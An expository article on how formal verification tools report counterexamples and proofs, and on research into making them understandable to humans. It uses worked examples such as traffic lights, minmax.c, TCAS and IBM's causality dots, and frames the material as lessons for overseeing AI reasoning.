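# Explaining Counterexamples and Machine Proofs to People: Lessons for Overseeing Superhuman Reasoning

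## How formal tools report errors and proofs, and what a human checker needs

Formal verification uses mathematical logic and computer programs to prove that a system works as intended or that a theorem is true. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or what the theorem says, and a tool then checks the system or the proof against it. Engineers use these tools on circuits, cars, railway signals and aircraft software, and mathematicians use them to check proofs. The output is exact and another machine can recheck it, but it is harder for people to follow, because an error report may be a long list of variable values and some proofs are too long for anyone to read.

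Researchers have worked on making this output easier to understand since the early 2000s. Their work is now relevant to a newer problem. AI systems write proofs and programs that the people who receive them could not have written, and someone, called the overseer, still has to accept or reject the result.

### Three tools and their output

A model checker is a program that explores the possible behaviours of a system model and reports whether any of them violates the specification. If one does, the program prints a counterexample that shows the violation. This is usually a trace, which is a sequence of system states that each give the values of the variables at one step. If none does, the program traditionally prints only the word "true".

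A SAT solver determines whether some choice of true and false values for the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. If such a choice exists, the solver prints it, and anyone can check it by substituting the values into the formula. If none exists, there is nothing to substitute, so the solver prints a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, report that the SAT competitions have required certificates for almost a decade, and that one invalid certificate disqualifies a solver from the main track.

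In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a program writes the proof as code. The kernel, a small trusted part of the software, checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. Errors outside the kernel do not make its verdict wrong.

Certificates and kernels both let people trust a small checker instead of a large, complex program. *A framework for proof certificates in finite state exploration* (2015) explains that this is practical because verifying a model checker itself may be extremely hard, and unattractive while its developers are still revising it. The paper also warns that if every kind of evidence needs its own trusted checker, the problem of trust may be no smaller than before. *Certification for mu-calculus with winning strategies* (2014) addresses this problem by combining certificates with a kernel. An untrusted model checker generates the certificates, and the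 function that checks them has itself been checked by the kernel of PVS, another proof assistant.

### Two traffic lights

Take a crossing with a north light and an east light, which must never both be green. In the model each light is red, ready or green; a ready light still shows red but will turn green at the next step. A sensor on each road detects waiting cars. There is also a pedestrian button, which switches on a lamp and does nothing else. The controller applies three rules to both lights at every step:

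- A red light with a car waiting becomes ready, provided the other light is not green.
- A ready light turns green.
- A green light stays green while cars keep coming, and otherwise turns red.

The crossing starts with both lights red and both roads empty. A model checker would return this counterexample, or one that differs from it only in details:

| Step | North light | East light | Car on north road | Car on east road | Button |
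|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | no | no | off |
| 2 | red | red | yes | yes | off |
| 3 | ready | ready | yes | yes | on |
| 4 | green | green | yes | yes | on |

The fault is in the first rule, which checks whether the other light is green but not whether it is about to turn green. The table doesn't show which rule is at fault, so a reader has to work backward from the failure to find it.

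Engineers state the specification exactly in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Here n means "the north light is green" and e means "the east light is green".

| Operator | Symbols | True at a given step when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G p or □p | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬(n ∧ e): the lights are never both green |
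| eventually | F p or ◇p | p holds now or at some later step | F e: the east light turns green at some point |
| next | X p or ○p | p holds at the following step | G (north ready → X n): a ready north light is green one step later |
| until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬e U n: the north light does turn green, and the east light is not green before it |

These are the operators of linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe single runs of a system. Two of them, next and until, are enough to define the others. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) define "eventually p" as "true until p" and "always p" as "not eventually not p".

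The traffic-light specification is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example G (car on east road → F e), "every car waiting on the east road eventually gets a green light". No finite stretch of waiting proves that a liveness property is violated. Suppose an engineer repairs the controller so that a red light becomes ready only when the other light is red, and north goes first when cars wait on both roads. The lights are now never both green. But if cars keep coming from the north, the north light turns green at step 4 and stays green, and the driver on the east road waits forever. The counterexample is a few opening steps followed by a loop, which verification researchers call a lasso.

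### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking a formula against a single trace takes little computation. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, 2012) describes the standard method, which works backwards from the last step. At step 4 of the table both lights are green, so ¬(n ∧ e) is false there, and so is G ¬(n ∧ e). At step 3 the lights are not both green, but G ("always") also requires ¬(n ∧ e) to hold from step 4 on, so G ¬(n ∧ e) is false at step 3 too, and at steps 2 and 1 for the same reason. Each part of the formula needs a fixed amount of work per step, so the running time is at most quadratic in the size of the formula plus the length of the trace.

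Finding the trace is harder. Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that deciding whether a whole system satisfies an LTL formula is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which temporal operators the formula may contain (cited in Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008, *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL*). For both kinds of problem, the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size. The number of states adds to the difficulty. The crossing has only 72 combinations of values, but each additional yes/no variable doubles that number.

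So a reader who could never have found a counterexample can still check it, one row at a time. The opposite verdict gives the reader no such single case, because "the lights are never both green" is a claim about all runs. A SAT solver makes the difference visible. To look for a failure at step 4, a model checker can write four copies of the variables, s₁ to s₄, and ask whether this formula can be true:

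Start(s₁) ∧ Rules(s₁, s₂) ∧ Rules(s₂, s₃) ∧ Rules(s₃, s₄) ∧ n₄ ∧ e₄

With the faulty controller, the formula can be made true, and the table above lists the values that do so. With the repaired controller, it cannot, as the solver's certificate proves. But the certificate only rules out a failure at step 4. Each later step needs its own formula, and the number of steps is unlimited.

The usual solution is an inductive invariant, a statement that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies the specification. For the repaired crossing, "at least one light is red" works. Both lights are red at the start. If both are red, the priority rule lets only one of them become ready; if one is already ready or green, the other has to stay red. And if one light is red, the two are not both green. The specification itself is not an inductive invariant, because a step can break it. When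 both lights are ready, the specification holds, but one step later both are green. No run of the repaired controller reaches that state, but an inductive invariant must be preserved from every state that satisfies it, reachable or not. A person or program therefore has to find a stronger statement.

The organisers of the 2024 Hardware Model Checking Competition required evidence for both verdicts. A failing circuit needed a trace that a simulator could replay, and a passing circuit needed a "witness circuit" that carries an inductive invariant. Froleyks and colleagues found that checking all the evidence for the 248 problems the winning program solved added 34% to the total running time. Replaying traces accounted for only 2% of that added time, although roughly 30% of the problems solved at the competition were failing circuits. The witness circuits were on average 1.74 times the size of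 the original circuits. A machine can easily check a circuit of that size, but a person who could not see why the original was safe is unlikely to learn it from a larger one.

A verdict is easy to read when one case settles it, and that verdict can be a pass as well as a failure. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) studies CTL, a branching-time logic in which a specification can say that something is possible. One run is enough to show that "the east light can turn green" is true, but a counterexample to it has to cover every run.

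Certificates for the hard verdicts have a limit that engineering is unlikely to remove. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, note that the certificates of all current model checkers can grow exponentially long in the worst case, and that this is unavoidable unless two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Their tool replaces the certificate with a series of random questions. They illustrate the idea with two networks of points and lines. A powerful program, the prover, claims that the networks differ in more than their labels. A weak program, the verifier, picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks really differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of passing k rounds is at most 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million after twenty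 rounds.

In experiments by Czerner and colleagues that gave the prover up to 15 minutes per problem, the verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds, and the chance of accepting a wrong answer stayed below three in ten million. But their model checker was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established one. They have in mind a client with little computing power that relies on a strong but untrusted server, which is close to the overseer's position.

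### What an overseer needs to know

Here, the oversight problem is that of a person judging an argument they could not have produced. That person may want to know whether the claim is established, whether it is the claim they wanted, or why it holds. A tool can fully answer one of these questions without addressing the others.

Certificates, kernels and random questioning all establish the claim. After twenty rounds with the two networks, the verifier has very good reason to believe that they differ, but still could not point to a single difference.

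A proof that a system meets its specification cannot show that the specification says what the overseer wanted. The repaired controller provably never shows two green lights, but it can leave a driver waiting forever. A controller that kept both lights red all day would also pass. A strange run in a counterexample can show an engineer that the specification forbids something harmless or that the model allows something impossible, which a bare "true" result cannot do.

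Frenkel and Rutman Moshe observe that even a proof of correctness or incorrectness does not always make clear why a claim holds. Their example is an arbiter, a device that grants two users access to a shared resource. This one is biased, so once user 1 has made a request, user 2 never gets access again. In their counterexample, both users send requests at every step forever, and user 1 gets every grant. From this trace they extract a "minimal sufficient reason", a set of events that forces the outcome and contains no unnecessary events. Here the only event in the set is user 1's request at the first step. They also define a contrastive explanation, the nearest trace in which the outcome does not occur. For the crossing, cars arriving on both roads at step 2 are a sufficient reason for the collision. This correctly explains the run, but an engineer who wants to fix the controller needs an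 explanation that refers to its rules.

A certificate that a machine can check is sometimes also a good explanation for people. For example, "at least one light is red" certifies that the repaired crossing is safe and is also a fair explanation of why. A witness circuit with thousands of gates serves the same logical purpose but explains nothing to most readers.

### Why engineers find raw counterexamples hard

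A trace is the easiest output of these tools to understand, but engineers still struggle with it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 116 publications and collected five reasons. Counterexamples are often long and cryptic. Many of their states are irrelevant to the error. Many of their variables are too, such as the pedestrian button in the crossing example. Engineers do the debugging by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Finally, the trace shows a symptom of the error without marking its source in the model. The specification can be as hard to read as the trace. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021) notes that real specifications can fill hundreds of pages, and that engineers have to trace a violation back to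 them manually.

In an earlier survey, *Counterexamples in Model Checking*, Debbi (2018) writes that one counterexample may not be enough to understand the system's behaviour. However, a model checker that prints many of them gives no guidance on which to read, and several may carry the same diagnostic information.

Researchers have mostly responded in three ways. Minimization removes every part of an output that is not needed to show the same result, such as the button column in the table. Abstraction replaces detailed behaviours with a coarser description that covers them, such as "cars arrive on both roads at once, whatever the button does". Trace explanation keeps the trace and marks or describes the parts that caused the violation.

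Minimization is the most common way of processing a counterexample in the 2022 survey, appearing in 38 of the 116 publications, but the smallest counterexample is not always the clearest. Rensink found that the smallest evidence for an "until" property leaves out facts that a reader wants, so he added them back and called the result natural evidence. Animation can also mislead. Kaleeswaran and colleagues describe a railway project that gave up on animating its counterexamples and used sentences instead, because the animation would show two trains on the same stretch of track and viewers would mistake that moment for the error.

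Little is known about how well these methods work for readers. Of the 97 publications in the survey that evaluated their method, 85 relied on worked cases and only six ran a user study. The survey also found that most methods start from the model checker's own input language, which suggests their designers had fellow experts in mind.

Debbi sorts the methods for explaining a trace into two families. The first uses only the failing trace and looks for the smallest change that would remove the failure. The second, which Debbi describes as more widely adopted, compares the failing trace with successful ones and treats the differences as possible causes.

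## Comparing a failing program run with the nearest successful one

Comparing a failing run with a successful one helps only if the two are alike. Two runs on unrelated inputs differ almost everywhere, and most of the differences have nothing to do with the error. In *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (2004), Groce therefore computes the successful run that differs least from the counterexample. The tool, explain, works on C programs and prints the differences between the two runs to explain the failure.

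### A cause makes a difference

The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account of causation. For Lewis, an effect depends on a cause if the effect is also absent in the possible worlds that lack the cause but are otherwise most similar to the actual one. In Groce's illustration, Larry slips on a banana peel that Curly dropped. To decide whether Larry's slip depended on Curly dropping the peel, we imagine that Curly didn't drop it and change as little else as possible. A world where Moe drops a second peel doesn't count, because it contains an extra change.

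Critics have attacked Lewis's criteria for measuring how similar two worlds are. Program runs avoid much of this trouble, since an engineer can execute any run and count the differences. Let a be the failing run, e the error, c a suspected cause, and d(a, b) the distance between runs a and b. In Groce's definition, e depends on c if both are true in a, and if some run b has neither c nor e and satisfies

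d(a, b) < d(a, b′) for every run b′ that lacks c but still has e.

In other words, removing the cause and the error together takes a smaller change than removing the cause and keeping the error. (IBM's method for marking hardware traces relies on a later definition of cause, by Halpern and Pearl.)

An engineer can apply this test only after suspecting a particular c. The explain tool is meant for an engineer who has no suspect yet, so it searches for the smallest change to run a that makes the error disappear.

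### Finding the nearest successful run

The search starts from CBMC, a model checker for C that turns a program into a formula for a SAT solver, much like the four-step formula for the crossing. CBMC unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of rounds and gives every assignment in the program its own variable. A program that sets `most` on line 4 and may set it again on line 7 therefore has two variables for it. Every run then becomes a list of values for the same variables, including the outcome of each "if". The distance is the number of variables on which two runs disagree:

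d(a, b) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(n)

Δ(i) is 0 if both runs give variable i the same value and 1 if they don't, so a change from 3 to 4 counts as much as a change from 3 to 4,000,000.

Once CBMC has found a counterexample, `explain` builds a second formula whose solutions are the runs that satisfy the specification. It adds the Δ variables and passes the result to a solver that minimizes the sum of those variables. The solver returns a successful run that is at least as close to the counterexample as any other within the limit on loop rounds.

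Groce's example, minmax.c, should put the smallest of three numbers in `least` and the largest in `most`. With the inputs renamed x, y and z, its working lines are:

```
 3   least = x
 4   most = x
 6   if most < y:
 7       most = y
 8   if most < z:
 9       most = z
10   if least > y:
11       most = y       <- fault: should set least
12   if least > z:
13       least = z
14   assert least <= most
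```

The assertion on line 14 is the specification. Suppose the inputs are 3, 1 and 2. `least` and `most` both start at 3, and the conditions on lines 6 and 8 are false. On line 10, 3 is greater than 1, so line 11 runs and puts 1 into `most` instead of `least`. Line 13 then sets `least` to 2, and the assertion fails because 2 is greater than 1.

CBMC's formula has 17 variables for this program. The nearest successful runs differ from the failing one in four of them. One such run changes z to 0, and another changes y to 2:

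| Value | Failing run: 3, 1, 2 | z changed: 3, 1, 0 | y changed: 3, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| z | 2 | **0** | 2 |
| Line 7's value for `most` (line does not run) | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Line 9's value for `most` (line does not run) | 2 | **0** | 2 |
| Line 11's value for `most` | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Line 13's value for `least` | 2 | **0** | 2 |
| `most` at the assertion | 1 | 1 | **2** |
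| `least` at the assertion | 2 | **0** | 2 |

The other nine values are the same in all three runs.

Groce's own counterexample has much larger inputs, ranked in the same order, and the solver changed the third input to 0. The report lists lines 9 and 13, both of which are correct. It omits line 11 because that line did the same thing in both runs. The reader has to infer the fault. The assertion holds when the smallest number comes third instead of second, so the program must be losing the smallest number when it comes second, and line 11 is the line that runs in that case.

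The run that changes y to 2 is just as near, and a report based on it would name line 11. In a longer journal article, also titled *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, Groce, Chaki and colleagues explain that the tool chooses arbitrarily when several runs are equally near. In their version of minmax.c, the inputs were 1, 0 and 1. The solver changed the second input, and the list included the faulty line. So whether a reader sees that line can depend on which run the tool happens to choose.

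Both "successful" runs in the table also give a wrong answer. The largest of 3, 1 and 0 is 3, but the program ends with `most` equal to 1. For 3, 2 and 2, it ends with `most` equal to 2. The runs pass because the assertion requires only that `least` not exceed `most`. The tool compares a failing run with one that meets the specification, so if the specification is weak, the "successful" run may be wrong too.

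Groce proves that the error depends, in the sense defined above, on the reported differences taken together. Suppose another run matches the successful run on every reported value but still fails. It must differ from the successful run at some other point, where the successful run matched the original failure, so it is further from the original failure than the successful run is. Groce also notes that this proof works for any successful run, however distant. Choosing the nearest one keeps the list of differences short, but the theorem does not guarantee that a short list will be useful.

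### Removing differences that do not matter

Even the nearest successful run contains irrelevant differences. Changing z to 0 also changes the value that line 9 would have assigned, although line 9 runs in neither case. The irrelevant difference is less obvious in Groce's second example, slice.c, where three variables a, b and c start at 1. The program adds 5, 6 and 4 to them if the first input is positive, and 6, 5 and 4 if the second is positive. The assertion requires that a or b be less than 10. When both inputs are positive, a and b reach 12 and the assertion fails. The nearest successful run sets the second input to 0, which leaves a at 6, b at 7 and c at 5.

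The variable c has nothing to do with the assertion. Ordinary program slicing, which keeps only the statements that can affect a chosen value, would remove it. But slicing would keep both a and b, and a change in either one is enough to satisfy the assertion. Groce's delta-slicing looks for the smallest subset of the differences that still makes the assertion true. It runs the solver again with looser rules. Each variable v that differed between the two runs must now satisfy

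(v = its value in the failing run) ∨ (v = its value in the successful run ∧ v = what the program computes for it)

and every other variable keeps its old value. For slice.c the solver retains three changes: the second input, the condition that tests it, and the drop in b from 12 to 7. The variable a goes back to 12. No real run of the program ends with a at 12 and b at 7, but the user sees only the list of changes, and each of them comes from a real run. On the minmax.c list with z changed to 0, the same procedure removes line 9 and leaves line 13.

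### Five faults in an aircraft system

TCAS is a collision avoidance system that US commercial aircraft carry. Groce used a 173-line TCAS component that decides what to advise the pilot, and 41 faulty versions of it from a standard collection of test programs. Assertions from an earlier study were strong enough to expose the fault in five versions, which Groce examined in detail.

Line 100 of version 1 uses "greater than" where it should use "greater than or equal to". The counterexample passes through 90 states and violates an assertion of the form "if P, then not Q". Roughly, P means that climbing would leave too little distance to the other aircraft while descending would leave enough, and Q means that the program recommends a climb.

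The first explanation was useless. In the nearest successful run, one distance was 159 instead of 400, which made P false. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the assertion held regardless of the faulty line. The user had to add an assumption that P is true and run the tools again. In the new nearest successful run, a distance was 504 instead of 500, and the first computed value to differ was on line 100.

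The new list still had fourteen entries, and none of them showed what was wrong with line 100. *Understanding Counterexamples with explain* (Groce, Kroening and Lerda, 2004) describes the work left to the user in a similar session. The user notices that the distance in the failing run was 500, exactly the threshold in the comparison, and that the error disappeared when the distance was no longer 500. This suggests that > should be ≥. The user edits the line, and the model checker reports that the program now meets its specification.

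Four of the five versions needed an assumption like this. Groce and colleagues expect that a tool could add it automatically, because the "if … then" form of the assertion is easy to detect. For version 41, the user also had to add a second assumption, that TCAS was active, because it was not active in the nearest successful run. Seeing the need for this second assumption takes a good knowledge of how TCAS works. An overseer without that knowledge could accept an explanation that is correct but irrelevant.

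Groce scored the reports with a measure borrowed from Manos Renieris and Steven Reiss. It treats the program as a network in which two lines are neighbours if one depends on the other. An imaginary reader starts with the reported lines, then reads their neighbours, then the neighbours of those, and so on, stopping at the first layer that contains a faulty line. The score is the share of the program left unread, so higher is better.

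| TCAS version | Raw counterexample | First explanation | First explanation, sliced | With added assumptions, sliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 31 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.88 | none needed |
| 41 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

With the right assumptions, every report scored at least 0.88 and took only a few seconds to compute. The scores of zero come from explanations that had included the faulty line only because an input change happened to affect it. Slicing removed the line as irrelevant. When slicing leaves a nearly empty list, Groce and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning that the tool has picked the wrong run for comparison.

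They also tried minimizing the sliced list directly, instead of first finding the nearest complete run. This made the explanations worse, with the best scores averaging 0.55 across the five versions, against 0.91 for the two-step method. In version 1, the shortest list came from a run in which TCAS computed no advice at all. That run was very different from the failure, but slicing removed most of the differences from the list.

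Groce reports one larger case, a 2,991-line part of a real-time operating system's kernel. In 158 seconds, explain reduced the 58-step counterexample to a correct three-line report. The journal article, whose figures for this case differ somewhat, traces the error to a missing return statement, which lets the program release the same lock twice. Comparing runs cannot point to a missing line, but the report leads to the four-line block where the statement belongs.

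The kernel example also shows a weakness in the score. In the journal article, the explanation scores 0.99, but the raw counterexample, which is more than 450 lines long, scores 0.97. Almost any report that includes the faulty line will score well if the program is large enough. When Groce and colleagues measured against the length of the counterexample instead of the whole program, the explanation scored 0.81 and the raw counterexample scored 0.00.

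### Comparing with every correct trace

*From Symptom to Cause* (Ball, Naik and Rajamani, 2003), which came a year before explain, describes a different way to use successful runs in SLAM, Microsoft's model checker for C programs. The method looks for steps in the failing trace that occur in no correct trace, so it doesn't need to measure distance between runs. In the paper's example, a program acquires a lock, releases it on only one branch of an "if", and then tries to acquire it again. The method reports the branch without the release because it is the only part of the failing trace that no correct trace contains. It then blocks that branch and runs the model checker again, which can reveal a second error with a separate cause.

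SLAM found 15 error traces in Windows device drivers, each between 44 and 248 steps long. For 11 of them, the method narrowed the cause to between one and seven steps, and Ball and colleagues confirmed by hand that these were the real causes. In three others, every step of the failing trace also appeared in some correct trace, so the method had no steps to report. In the last, SLAM's simplified model of the driver contained a correct trace that the real driver could never follow.

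The method would also report nothing for the minmax.c fault, because the passing inputs 3, 2, 2 take the same path through the program as the failing inputs 3, 1, 2. Groce's distance detects a difference because it counts values as well as branches. Ball and colleagues considered comparing values too, and found that this catches such errors but marks everything from the cause to the end of the trace. However, their method has no ties to break, and an irrelevant nearest run does not distort its results.

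### Do programmers recognise a faulty line?

Groce's scores are based on an imaginary reader who recognises a faulty line on sight. Parnin and Orso tested that assumption on 34 graduate students in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). The study used Tarantula, a tool that runs many tests and ranks a program's lines by how suspicious they are, placing those that run mainly in failing tests near the top. Parnin and Orso name the explain tool and SLAM's method among the techniques that share the assumption.

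The students had 30 minutes for each of two faults. One was in a Tetris game, where a square block rose when the player rotated it, and the other was in NanoXML, a 4,408-line library that reads XML files. In the main experiment, 24 students used the ranked list for one fault and an ordinary debugger for the other. On Tetris they averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it, but the difference was not statistically significant on either task. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, those with the list were clearly faster on Tetris (8 minutes 51 seconds against 14 minutes 28 seconds). But Parnin and Orso selected this group afterwards by how well the students had done, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

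The logs are more direct evidence about the assumption. Ten students clicked on the faulty line in the list and left usable records. Only one of them stopped using the tool at that point, and the other nine continued for another ten minutes on average.

The position of the faulty line also seemed to matter little. For another ten students, Parnin and Orso compared the original lists with altered ones, which moved the NanoXML fault up from 83rd place to 16th and the Tetris fault down from 7th to 35th. Neither change had a significant effect, although groups of five are too small to rule out an effect. Several students gave up on the list after too many false leads, even though a reader who worked down to 83rd place would inspect under 2% of NanoXML.

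This is strong evidence against the score but weaker evidence about the tool explain. Many of the students asked for the variables' values during the run and for a reason why each line was on the list. Tarantula's list gave them neither, while explain prints the changed values and links them in a chain from input to assertion. Groce and colleagues did not test explain on readers, so nobody knows whether the chain would have helped. The ranked list did have one advantage. Several students without it made the Tetris symptom disappear by changing the rotation code but left the fault in place, and no student who used the list proposed such a repair.

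Later experiments had mixed results on how useful ranked lists are. *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (2016) tracked the attention of 207 participants across 17 debugging tasks. The debugging tool tended not to make them more efficient and may have slightly weakened their ability to detect faults. Participants usually just skimmed the lines it pointed out. Those who looked at the program only briefly at first tended to debug inefficiently, which suggests that understanding the code mattered more than getting to the right line quickly.

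Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* (2016), objected that both experiments had used students and either very few faults or artificial faults in tiny programs. They gave 36 professional developers 16 real faults from four open-source Java projects:

| Group | Position of the faulty line in the list | Faults fixed | Average time per successful fix |
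|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool | 1st to 5th | 98% | 11.4 minutes |
| Mediocre tool | 6th to 10th | 94% | 16.4 minutes |
| No tool | no list | 77% | 26.5 minutes |

All the differences in time were statistically significant. The averages exclude failed attempts, which were most common without a tool, so they probably understate the benefit. However, Xia and colleagues made the lists themselves instead of using a real tool. They placed the faulty line near the top and filled the other places with randomly chosen lines that had run during the tests. The experiment therefore measures how much a reliable tool would help professionals, but it doesn't show that such a tool exists.

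Xia and colleagues agree with Parnin and Orso that developers don't understand a fault just by seeing the faulty line. Their participants used the list to decide where to pause the program and look at its values. One fault was a division of two whole numbers that dropped the fraction. None of the three developers without a tool fixed it, while all three with the accurate tool did, in 7 to 16 minutes. One developer who had the tool said that the faulty line was second on the list, but that the problem became clear only when the debugger showed a whole number where there should have been a fraction.

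Orso later helped build a tool around this kind of checking. The tool, described in *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), replaces the fixed list with an interactive search that uses the developer's feedback to choose where to look next. In an experiment with 24 people and four faults, participants who had the tool found more faults, and found them faster. But the feedback, like the assumptions in the TCAS study, has to come from someone who can tell correct behaviour from incorrect.

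## Marking the causes of failure in hardware traces at IBM

Groce's tool and SLAM need the program as well as the failing trace. IBM's tool for hardware traces needs only the trace and the specification, because it only shows where on the trace the specification fails and leaves the user to find the bug.

In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009) describe a division of work in which a logic designer writes the circuit and a verification engineer writes the specification, runs the model checker and gets a counterexample. The engineer does not try to repair the circuit, but first needs to know at which clock cycle the specification fails and, if it combines several conditions, which of them failed. The engineer can work out both from the signals in the specification, without knowing the design.

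If the specification is "ERROR never occurs", the engineer can find the failure by scanning one signal, but if it involves several signals and an operator such as "until", the engineer has to compare values across many cycles. RuleBase PE, IBM's formal verification platform, therefore puts red dots on the values that caused the failure whenever a user opens a trace.

### Suzy's rock and Billy's rock

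The test Groce took from Lewis counts something as a cause only if the failure disappears without it. This test can miss real causes, as Beer and colleagues show with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so the test doesn't count her throw as a cause.

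Halpern and Pearl proposed a fix in *Causes and Explanations*, first published in 2001. They apply the test under a contingency, a supposed change to the other facts. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle still shatters, but only because Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, points out that this seems to make Billy's throw a cause too, since we could equally suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. Most people reject that conclusion. Chockler, who also worked on the IBM tool, explains that a more detailed model avoids it. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) gives the equations:

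- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws ∧ ¬(Suzy hits)
- bottle shatters = Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits

Halpern (2015) revised the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* so that a contingency can hold facts only at their actual values. In the story, Billy's rock does not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw, Suzy's rock still hits, and the bottle shatters whatever else we hold fixed. An algorithm in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) finds the right fact to hold fixed and reports Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause.

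So whether Billy's throw counts as a cause depends on how much detail the model contains. IBM's tool uses the older definition with a very simple model, in which each value on the trace can change without affecting any other.

### Which values get a dot

Beer and colleagues treat the trace as a table with one entry for each signal at each step. They cut it off at the first step by which the specification has definitely failed, because in their experience the first failure interests users most. Three definitions then determine the causes:

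- An entry has a bottom value if it is 0 and its signal appears in the specification under an even number of negations, or if it is 1 and its signal appears under an odd number. The "if" part of an "if … then" counts as one negation. Roughly, a bottom value is one that can only work against the specification. A signal that appears both ways has a bottom value whether it is 0 or 1.
- An entry is critical if the specification is false on the trace and switching that entry alone makes it true or leaves it undecided until later steps.
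- An entry is a cause if there is a set A of other entries with bottom values such that the specification is still false after we switch everything in A, and the entry is then critical. The set A is the contingency, and it may be empty.

The specification G (a ∧ b ∧ c) means that a, b and c are always true. If all three are false at every step of a trace, the specification fails at step 1, so only the three values at that step matter.

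| Entries switched at step 1 | a | b | c | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | false |
| b and c | 0 | 1 | 1 | false |
| a, b and c | 1 | 1 | 1 | undecided |

Switching a, b or c alone doesn't change the outcome, so none of the three is critical on the original trace. But once we switch b and c, the value of a decides the outcome, so a is a cause, with A = {b, c}. By symmetry, b and c are causes too, and all three get a dot.

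The dots look alike, although some causes matter more than others. Chockler and Halpern measure the difference with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter has responsibility 1. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to change sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In the trace, a, b and c each have responsibility 1/3.

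### A transaction that starts too early

The main example in the IBM paper is about transactions on a circuit. The signal START begins a transaction and END ends it. Some time later STATUS_VALID arrives. A new transaction must not begin before STATUS_VALID has arrived for the old one and the circuit has indicated READY. In temporal logic:

G ((¬START ∧ ¬STATUS_VALID ∧ END) → X [¬START U (STATUS_VALID ∧ READY)])

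On the counterexample in the paper, START comes on too early in state 9. That entry gets a dot because switching it off removes the failure without any contingency. A shorter trace of the same kind shows the whole pattern, with ● for a red dot:

| Step | START | END | STATUS_VALID | READY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 ● | 1 ● | 0 ● | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 ● |
| 4 | 1 ● | 0 | 0 ● | 1 |

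The first transaction ends at step 2, and the next one starts at step 4. STATUS_VALID arrived at step 3, but READY was off at that step, and the dot beside STATUS_VALID shows this problem. READY came on at step 4, but by then STATUS_VALID had gone off again. An engineer who glanced at the table might notice only that STATUS_VALID had arrived and think that all was well.

Switching any one of the six marked values removes the failure, so the dots don't identify any one of them as wrong. The circuit may have started the second transaction too soon. Or the formula may be too strict, because it requires STATUS_VALID and READY to be on in the same cycle, while the English sentence could mean that each has to come on at some point. The dots on READY at step 3 and STATUS_VALID at step 4 draw the engineer's attention to that question, but answering it requires knowing what the specification was for.

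### Computing the dots

To find the exact causes, a program may have to search through the possible contingencies. With n other bottom values, there are 2ⁿ candidates for the set A. Testing one candidate only requires evaluating the formula on two altered traces, but Beer and colleagues prove that computing the exact set of causes is NP-complete. The exact computation may therefore be too slow for a tool whose user is waiting for the trace to appear.

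RuleBase PE therefore uses an approximation that never tries out a contingency. It first rewrites the formula so that negations apply only to single signals, turning "if P then Q" into "not P, or Q". It then works down from the whole formula to the signals:

- For a single signal, or its negation, it marks the value if that part of the formula is false at the current step.
- For "P and Q", it collects the marks from whichever of the two parts are false.
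- For "P or Q", it collects the marks from both parts if both are false. If either is true, it marks nothing, because the "or" has not failed.
- For "always P", it moves to the first step at which P is false and collects the marks for P there.

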